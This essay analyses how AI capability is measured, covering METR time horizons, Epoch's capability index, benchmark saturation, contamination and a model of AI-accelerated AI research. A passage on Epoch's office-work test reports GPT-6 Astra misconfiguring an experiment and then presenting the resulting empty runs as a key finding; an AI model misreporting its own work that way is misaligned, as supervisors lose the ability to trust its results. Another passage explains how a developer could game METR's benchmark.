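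Even for one specific danger, the risk depends on more than task length. Suppose breaking into a certain company's network would take an expert 27 hours, and an agent has a 27-hour horizon. If an attacker can make five attempts without being caught, and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of getting in at least once is 97%. But if the results are like GPT-5's, with a third of such tasks always out of reach, then over many targets the attacker will get into at most about two thirds of them, however many attempts they make. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, the attacker may want an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

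## Capability indexes and the missing unit

METR's time horizon mostly covers software work. A capability index is broader, using a statistical fit to a model's scores on many benchmarks to estimate its general ability as one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126, Claude Opus 4.5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. Researchers disagree about whether the index's points are all the same size, as a thermometer's degrees are.

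### How the index joins many benchmarks

A single benchmark can compare models only within a narrow range. Older tests are saturated, while the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Epoch gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Its formula is:

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

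Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a steeper benchmark, scores rise over a narrower range of ability, so a slightly better model scores much higher.

METR measures how difficult a task is by timing people. Epoch has only the scores, so it estimates ability, difficulty and steepness together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works despite the missing scores because models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together.

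Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, lists a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, a coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But it lists a steepness of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose three models have taken both tests and got exactly these scores, and nobody yet knows how the tests compare. We can compare them using the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. From each row to the next, the log odds rise by about 0.4 on WeirdML and 1.0 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI must be about two and a half times as steep. The middle model scores nearly 50% on both, so the two tests must be about equally difficult.

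Now add two models that have taken only one test each. Model A scored 59% on WeirdML, and model B scored 25% on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for ability gives:

A: 145.4 + ln(0.59 / 0.41) / 0.08 ≈ 150

B: 145.4 + ln(0.25 / 0.75) / 0.21 ≈ 140

Model A is ten points ahead of model B, although they have no test in common, and the formula predicts that A would score 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch wouldn't publish this result, because it requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. Single scores are noisy, and near the middle of the WeirdML curve, an error of five percentage points moves the estimate by 2.5 index points.

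The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Epoch therefore chooses the scale, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original paper's scale, GPT-5's ability was 2.65.

This simple statistical model predicts scores well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some of its errors follow a pattern of specialisation that a single number per AI model can't show. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

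### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How much we can learn from an index depends on its type of scale, and temperature illustrates the main types. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Someone without a thermometer can tell that soup is hotter than bathwater and bathwater is hotter than snow, but not by how much.

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so warming something from 20°C to 30°C is half as large a change as warming it from 100°C to 120°C. But its zero is just the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20°C is 293 K and 10°C is 283 K, so the first is about 3.5% hotter.

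Ranking two AI models by ability requires only an ordinal scale. Claiming that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing gains at different levels of ability. Claiming that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale. The triple product is measured on a ratio scale, since density, temperature and confinement time all have true zeros.

Epoch AI describes its index as an interval scale. According to its *FAQ*, the scale is linear, and in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Epoch does not claim that the index is a ratio scale, and it calls absolute values meaningless by themselves. It also warns that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

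### Where the intervals come from

In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI ability is an interval scale. If one student gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. A score that is only loosely connected to ability can still rank people correctly, but the connection must be almost exact for the score to show how much better one is than another.

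Lewis's discussion of the index starts with the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumed. The size of every gap between models depends on this curve. With it, improving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes about as much extra ability as improving from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the second improvement takes less than a third as much as the first. The data aren't enough to tell which is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried straight lines that level off at 0% and 100%, and they fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curves did.

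Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because switching every benchmark to another reasonable curve would leave the broad trend much the same. A bigger problem is the assumption that all the benchmarks have the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Suppose AI progress is slowing down, but each new benchmark is steeper than the last, so small improvements still produce large jumps in score. The fitting procedure can distinguish this from steady progress only because it assumes a common shape. Without that assumption, it can only rank the models.

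A researcher could instead collect benchmarks of equal steepness. Item response theory then becomes the Rasch model, in which an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, describes the Rasch model's special status as "the measurement model". Chess ratings use nearly the same equation. Lewis accepts that this approach would produce real intervals, but they would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Passing coding benchmarks is not the same as being good at software engineering, whereas winning games is almost the same as being good at chess.

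Lewis's next premise is that the benchmarks depend on the models. People design tests to separate the best current models from one another and from the models they expect soon, so the tests change as the models do. Since 2024, many of the new benchmarks have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills developers were training their models in. Adding such tests to the index gives more weight to the newest models' strengths.

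### The same picture on two axes

The index has risen in a roughly straight line since 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. METR's formula is also a form of item response theory, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's ability, so when ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially.

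The data support this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty purely from how models performed on several benchmarks. This difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people took to complete the tasks, and the resulting time horizons doubled about every six months.

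The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, shows how much the choice of axis matters. Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, compared with about four minutes for GPT-4.

| Measure | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |
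| Doublings of the time horizon | 6.2 | 1.3 | 21% |
| Minutes of time horizon | 289 | 426 | 147% |

The exact match between the top two rows is partly luck, since GPT-4's index score could be anywhere from 121 to 130. But the two measures agree on the relative size of the steps when horizons are counted in doublings.

Lewis's reductio uses the bottom row. If AI ability were proportional to the time horizon in minutes, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have added more ability than all earlier progress, including the invention of computers and language models. Lewis admits that this may be "a cheap shot". Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its error range is wide. On the 80% horizon, the step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than all progress before it on both horizons. Any quantity that keeps doubling produces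 such comparisons, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together.

The reductio works against anyone who treats hours as units of ability. METR doesn't do this, but people who say "AI is on an exponential" often do, without saying what is growing exponentially. Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from human beings, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A child takes a little longer than an adult to work out a multiplication, but an adult who isn't a mathematician might need weeks to answer a question from a doctoral exam. If the difficulty of the tasks models can handle rises steadily, their time horizons, measured in human hours, will then grow exponentially.

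Hours could still matter in themselves, because employers pay for them. Lewis takes this possibility seriously but finds only a loose connection so far. METR's studies found that AI slowed software engineers down by 20% when horizons were about one hour and, with many caveats, sped them up by 20% when horizons were about five hours.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Time horizons also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. If the two measures were independent, their agreement would be strong evidence that AI progress had sped up.

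Lewis proposes that both measures contain the same distortion. In Epoch's fit, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's suite has a similar division, because roughly the easiest quarter is very short software tasks that METR made separately from the longer ones. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, since they require many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore raise scores faster once models reached the longer tasks, and METR's scores did start to rise faster at about that point.

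This explanation fits well with the odd result that Opus 4.6's time horizon falls by about 25% if someone edits METR's data so that the model passes all the short tasks it failed. This probably happens because METR fits one curve to two kinds of task. Perfect results on the short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already tested for acceleration more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of trend to early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. The measures were the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics questions, and WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. Reasoning models started higher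 and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Lewis points out that WeirdML is one benchmark with no join between old and new tests, so an acceleration that was only a measurement artefact should disappear there. Both explanations fit, and results from one benchmark aren't enough to choose between them.

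The mathematics index is better evidence for Epoch's claim, because Epoch fitted it to individual questions and let each question have its own steepness. But it too combines an older, shallower test with newer, steeper ones. Lewis thinks its bend may be smaller than the main index's, as we would expect if the bend were an artefact, but he doesn't put much weight on this.

The artefact theory can't explain why time horizons were doubling faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster still by November 2026, because models crossed the join in 2024. METR's switch to harder tasks might account for some of the latest change, but probably not all. Lewis also acknowledges that the newer benchmarks may be steeper, in which case Epoch's method would have corrected for this properly and the acceleration would be real.

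Even if the change was real, its timing and size are uncertain. The index began rising faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the same April break and estimated that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But when its researchers ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

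Progress probably sped up on mathematics, coding and other work with checkable answers. Developers had found a new training method suited to this kind of work, and several measures rose faster soon afterwards. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Estimates of the size of the speed-up, from 40% to threefold, are much less reliable, because each depends on how evenly the points on its scale are spaced.

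### What an uneven scale can still do

Lewis's argument leaves the ranking of models mostly intact. The index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, and Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 by more than their error ranges. Close rankings remain uncertain for ordinary statistical reasons. Claude Fable 5's range is 159 to 166 and GPT-5.5 Pro's is 159 to 165, so either could be the better model. The order can also depend on how heavily the index weights coding and vision.

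Predicted benchmark scores also stay the same if someone stretches one part of the ability scale and redraws every benchmark's curve to match. The index can therefore help forecast when models will reach 90% on a benchmark, even if one point on the index doesn't always represent the same gain in ability.

Epoch can also show that its average rate of progress doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on the old scale, with a central estimate of 0.54. Scores on benchmarks that AI companies advertise implied abilities only 0.12 units higher than scores on other benchmarks, a difference that could easily be chance. These checks make it unlikely that the upward trend comes from a few odd or gamed benchmarks, but they don't show whether a unit means the same at the bottom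 of the scale as at the top.

The one comparison Epoch reported counts against the claim that equal jumps on its index are equally impressive. Many people thought GPT-4 was a bigger improvement on GPT-3 than GPT-5 was on GPT-4, but the original index put the first jump at about 0.6 units and the second at about 1.0. Epoch's researchers suggested that the early data were sparse, and that several notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump feel smaller. Lewis sees no reason why the units should have matched people's impressions. Impressions are a poor standard for judging whether two jumps are equal, but Epoch hasn't offered a better one.

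Claims about remaining distance have the least support, because the index has no target. Nobody knows what a model with a score of 200 could do. The original paper projected that the best models would reach about 4.4 on its own scale by October 2028, and converted that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks to explain what it might mean.

### The theory that temperature had

Fusion researchers don't have this problem with the triple product, because Lawson's calculation of heating and loss gives it a target. A machine's result is the same fraction of that target in any units. When the triple product was misleading, as in comparisons of TFTR with JET, the same theory explained why.

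Lewis hopes that AI measurement might be at the stage temperature measurement was at before thermodynamics. Early thermometers had problems that benchmark users would recognise. Mercury froze and alcohol boiled at temperatures people wanted to measure. The liquids also expanded unevenly, so mercury and alcohol thermometers that were set to match at certain points disagreed at temperatures in between. Scientists gradually improved the instruments and the theory together until they had a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

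A reader commenting on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that even the Kelvin scale's equal spacing is partly a choice. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so equal steps in kelvins are not equally difficult. The objection is fair, and fusion's missed dates show that it also applies to the triple product. An AI scale with a sound theory behind it could have the same limitation and still be a great improvement.

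*Position* (2025) likewise calls for AI evaluations to rest on a theory of capability. Lewis suggests some places to look for one. Scaling laws for prediction error are already fairly regular, and researchers might be able to break work down into basic actions whose success rates explain performance on larger tasks. AI systems are also easier to study than people because researchers can reset them and remove parts of them.

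Lewis doesn't expect this to happen soon. Different thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas one AI measure rises in a straight line and another exponentially. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water that researchers could use to check their scales. Until there is a theory, Lewis recommends asking about particular effects. For cyberattacks, these could include the number of incidents and the price of insurance. For AI in general, Lewis thinks economic figures are probably the least bad summary, because a dollar of revenue or a lost job already means something. Such figures would give poor early warning because they change only after AI has had its effect.

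## How benchmark saturation destroys the measurement

Incidents and economic figures come too late to warn anyone, so evaluators still have to test the models themselves. But models are reaching the maximum scores on these tests, and a saturated benchmark can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better than the last.

### The arithmetic near 100%

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and one scores 96% while the other scores 98%. If the questions are a random sample of many similar ones, each score has a standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to luck:

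√(p · (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points for the first model, 1.4 for the second, and 2.4 for the gap between them. The two-point gap is smaller than its own standard error, so the models could easily rank in the opposite order on another 100 questions.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make it reliable. Suppose the second model got everything right that the first did, plus two more. If two equally good models differed on just two questions, there would be a 50% chance that the same model would get both right.

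Yet the second model may be much better. It makes half as many mistakes, so its odds of answering correctly have roughly doubled. On the S-shaped curve that METR and Epoch AI both use, doubling the odds represents the same gain in ability anywhere on the curve.

| Odds of a right answer | Score | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1:1 to 2:1 | 50% to 67% | 17 | 6.9 |
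| From 4:1 to 8:1 | 80% to 89% | 9 | 5.1 |
| From 24:1 to 49:1 | 96% to 98% | 2 | 2.4 |

When scores are in the middle of the range, 100 questions are enough to detect the improvement, but near the top it would take about 560 questions for a two-point gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

More questions don't help if some of the official answers are wrong. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model can score 98% only by giving at least one wrong answer that matches the key, so the higher score could belong to the worse model.

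### A scale in hours runs out too

Saturation can also affect a time horizon, even though a time horizon has no maximum. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model fails.

Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time the tasks double in length, and the longest tasks available are twelve that each take people 16 hours.

| True 50% horizon | Expected successes on the twelve tasks |
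|---|---|
| 16 hours | 6 |
| 32 hours | 8 |
| 64 hours | About 10 |

Luck typically moves these numbers by one or two in either direction, so an agent that completes eight of the tasks could have a horizon anywhere from 16 to 64 hours. Running each task several times helps less than one might expect, because repeated runs mostly end the same way.

This happened to METR with Claude Opus 4.6. The interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the rate METR now measures. Most of the suite's 228 tasks were too easy to help narrow this interval. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, and 98% of the time on the 82 tasks under four minutes. Because it already succeeded so often on the longer tasks, its results on the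 shorter ones added almost no information.

The estimate therefore depended on a handful of long tasks. METR's Joel Becker said that one task more or less might have changed it from about 14.5 hours to eight or twenty (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The estimate fell to 12 hours after METR corrected its curve-fitting in March. The correction affected older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

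METR had known about the shortage of long tasks for months. Its announcement for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, put the model's time horizon in an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. METR doubted that the upper end was realistic and attributed it to the lack of long tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out the next month, and its interval was proportionally slightly wider than Opus 4.5's had been on the smaller suite.

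On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it used. The suite's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so measurements became unreliable at roughly half that length.

The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November can measure longer time horizons, but they make it difficult to compare old results with new ones. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean doubling about every eight months, whereas METR puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months. Progress may not have slowed, though. If Opus 4.6's true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be 3.8 months. The new tasks may also be harder than old tasks of the same length. The old suite's estimates of long horizons were too uncertain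 to tell these explanations apart.

### From release to saturation

MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics where random guessing scores 25%, remained useful for several years. Lee traces its scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, the year the test was released, to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Scores rose by less than four points over the next two years, with 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93%.

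Lee suggests that the differences among recent models could be random noise. Sampling error probably does not explain them, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and the standard error at a score of 90% is only a quarter of a point. Faulty questions are a bigger problem, because when the best models are within three or four points of the practical maximum, comparisons between them depend heavily on how each happens to answer questions that have no correct option.

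Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped write a harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam. The best score at its release in early 2025 was 13.4%. By April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%, still well short of saturation.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was supposed to be much harder to exhaust, but it lasted just over a year. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% (97.6% before rounding, according to the newsletter Latent Space) and calls the tier saturated.

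Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Epoch AI has published two of them and normally tests models on the other 41. Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, so a later model can beat it by at most one problem, however much better it is. With so few problems, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate on problems like these runs from about 87% to over 99%.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments that it must figure out. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But part of the jump over earlier models may come from how the models were tested. According to the software vendor MindStudio, Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the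 older models on OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. A later model can beat Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much better that model is.

Some benchmarks are not yet saturated. On Terminal Bench 4.0, which consists of long, messy jobs at a computer's command line, MindStudio reports scores of about 57.9% for OpenAI's Astra, 37.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. The test clearly separates the two OpenAI models, but it is unclear how long such gaps will last.

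### Leaks, training to the test and wrong answers

A saturated test can be sound. The models really can do the tasks, and the test has no harder ones. People often confuse saturation with faults that make the score misleading.

One such fault is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions and answers leak into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. A score well above 93% on MMLU would be a strong sign of contamination, since the model would have to reproduce the answer key's mistakes. The usual protection is to keep the problems secret, and Epoch AI has published only twelve of FrontierMath's 338. However, OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it didn't, which a good milestone metric would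 make unnecessary. The best check is to write new problems of the same difficulty and see whether the model does as well on them as on the old ones, since a model that had memorised the old answers would do worse.

New questions help much less when a developer trains a model for the test, because the model does learn the skill being tested. *How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could do this. At the time, METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models, and they leaned towards cybersecurity and training machine-learning models. A developer could collect similar exercises and train on them, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the model's measured time horizon. The post shows that this would be easy, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it. Milder forms are surely common, since developers train models on the kinds of work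 that customers and benchmarks reward. Evaluators have to give the model a different kind of work to find out how far the gain carries over.

Faulty questions usually push scores down instead. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correcting or removing. If the errors had caused every right answer to those 19 to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 62%.

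The real effect was probably smaller, but the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores jumped after the correction, although the leading models stayed in the lead. If scores had levelled off around 60% before June, many people would have concluded that AI had reached its limit in mathematics, when errors in the answer key were holding the scores down.

### Longer tasks

The obvious fix for a saturated test is a harder one. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says METR's problem is easy to solve because METR has the money to add long tasks.

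METR has to pay people at least $50 an hour to do each task while it times them, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee points out. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a member of METR's staff writing in a personal capacity, estimates that two human attempts at each task in a set of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At $50 an hour, the work would cost only $160,000, so the estimate assumes specialists who charge over $300 an hour, or a lot of failed attempts. Either sum is small compared with what companies spend on the models, but much more than academics are used to. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA had cost about $100,000.

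The bigger difficulty is time. Lee thought in April that adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep METR's test useful for at least a couple more years. Going from 30-hour to 160-hour tasks allows for 2.4 more doublings of the horizon, which would take about 16 months at the six or seven months per doubling that Lee assumed. At METR's November rate, it would take less than nine months, and METR would need some of that time to find the programmers, wait weeks for them to finish, and check the results. METR's staff member warns in the post that a new benchmark could be saturated before it is complete.

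### Grading by people

Evaluators can also stop requiring that a program be able to score the answer. In November, METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded.

In the second task, designing evaluations, METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The same summary reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence, because an evaluation can meet that standard and still be of no use to METR. The results show that models improved a lot in a year but still aren't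 much help. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's report, expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish.

Epoch AI tests models on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

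That doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the work, because they may be meeting the easier requirements first. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who missed the mistake would have been worse off than with no help.

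*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November and found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on Epoch's own capability index, so hand grading revealed a large difference that dozens of automatically scored benchmarks had missed.

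Unlike most benchmarks, Epoch's test has a meaningful target, but that target is fitness for one organisation's work, and reaching it is weak evidence about how dangerous a model is. The test also needs people to grade everything. Handing the grading to models would be risky, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch has already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first try. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score can then stay flat while models take over more of the work.

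Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave everyone the same job, making a program for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The job has no pass mark, so better models can keep improving the result until the program can't run any faster. But the study covered only one task, and such studies are slow. In their post, the METR staff member doubts that these studies can keep up with new releases well enough to guide decisions about them.

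A reader of that post suggests testing models on unsolved mathematical problems instead, since answers that don't exist yet can't leak. Each problem can be used only once, because its solution may end up in later training data, but several models can attempt a new batch at the same time. That would show which current model is best, though not how much better it is than last year's.

### Saturation as a lower bound

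A full score is still evidence of ability. A model that solves 40 of 41 research-level mathematics problems it hasn't seen is very good at mathematics, and we don't need a harder test to establish that. Opus 4.6's interval was also far more precise at the lower end than at the upper end, and even its lower bound of 5.3 hours was longer than METR's central estimate for the previous Opus model.

Some safety decisions need only a lower bound like this. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger protection against theft once it can break into 80% of the systems in a certain test. A model that scores 100% needs that protection, however much better at hacking it might be than the test can measure.

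A saturated test can't show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities fall short of some dangerous level, and for that they need a test the model fails. This is why the post by METR's staff member is about upper bounds. It forecasts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models. Some of the tests in companies' own safety frameworks are already saturated.

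A saturated test is not always proof of danger, because many tests are easier than causing the harm they stand for. A model might correctly answer every written question about growing viruses and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. A saturated score gives a lower bound on the model's ability only for the tasks in the test, and only if the model hasn't memorised the answers.

### Where the fusion comparison breaks down

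Fusion's triple product also stopped being useful at NIF, but only after the fuel had reached the target the metric was meant to track, and researchers could then use Q instead.

AI benchmarks saturate before anyone knows what score would indicate danger. Nobody has worked out that score for ExploitBench, for example, so a score of 100% could mean that models passed the dangerous level earlier without anyone noticing, or that the level is far above what the test can measure. In the second case, the test can't be used to track later models as they approach it.

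Suppose NIF's instruments had been unable to measure temperatures above 4 keV. Physicists would still have known from Lawson's calculation that the fuel needed to be much hotter, and they could have built a new instrument for that range. AI evaluators can build a harder test, but they don't know how hard it has to be.

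## AI's speed-up of AI research as the counterpart of energy gain

One process in AI does have a theoretical threshold, much like ignition in fusion. Fusion fuel ignites when the heat from its own reactions exceeds its losses. Similarly, AI systems can help build better AI systems, which then do more of the research, and a short calculation gives the condition under which this loop accelerates without extra human effort.

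In practice, people try to measure the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is with AI's help than it would be without it. The speed-up is roughly the counterpart of Q in fusion, because it measures how much the process adds to what people put in. A speed-up of 1 means that AI adds nothing.

### The condition r > 1

Take a company whose AI systems do all of its research on a fixed number of chips. Let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much AI work it gets from each chip, and let K be all the research it has done so far. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The model describes this with a single number, r, which is how many times A doubles each time K doubles:

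A = c · K^r

Here c is a constant. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done per year is proportional to A. With s as another constant:

research per year = s · A = s · c · K^r

Dividing by K gives the rate at which the stock of research grows:

growth rate of K = s · c · K^(r − 1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as research accumulates, even with no added people or chips. If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential at a steady rate. If r is below 1, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

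Lawson's condition requires alpha heating in fusion to outpace heat loss, just as the extra research effort from better software has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

The published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling of software efficiency took six months.

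| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 25 days |

Physicists use separate experiments to measure how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, then put the result into Lawson's formula. A ninefold uncertainty in that number would have made the formula nearly useless for planning a machine. Researchers, however, have to estimate r from the history of software, and r may change as AI takes over the work or the remaining ideas run out.

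Even a precise value of r wouldn't show how close a company was to the threshold. A tokamak team can move towards ignition by raising the density or the confinement time, whereas r mostly reflects how hard the research is. The share of the research that AI can do does change from year to year, but the calculation above assumes AI can do all of it. As long as people still do an essential part, they limit the pace, whatever the value of r.

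### Chips for experiments

The simple model also leaves out experiments. AI researchers must test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, and the company in the example has a fixed number. Under a common economic assumption, if labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises output by only 41%. The exponent in the growth rate becomes r/2 − 1, so r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

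That correction would rule out an r of 1.2 only if the estimate came from a period when staff and chips grew together. An estimate that already accounts for scarce chips shouldn't be lowered again, so anyone comparing values of r has to check what each estimate holds fixed.

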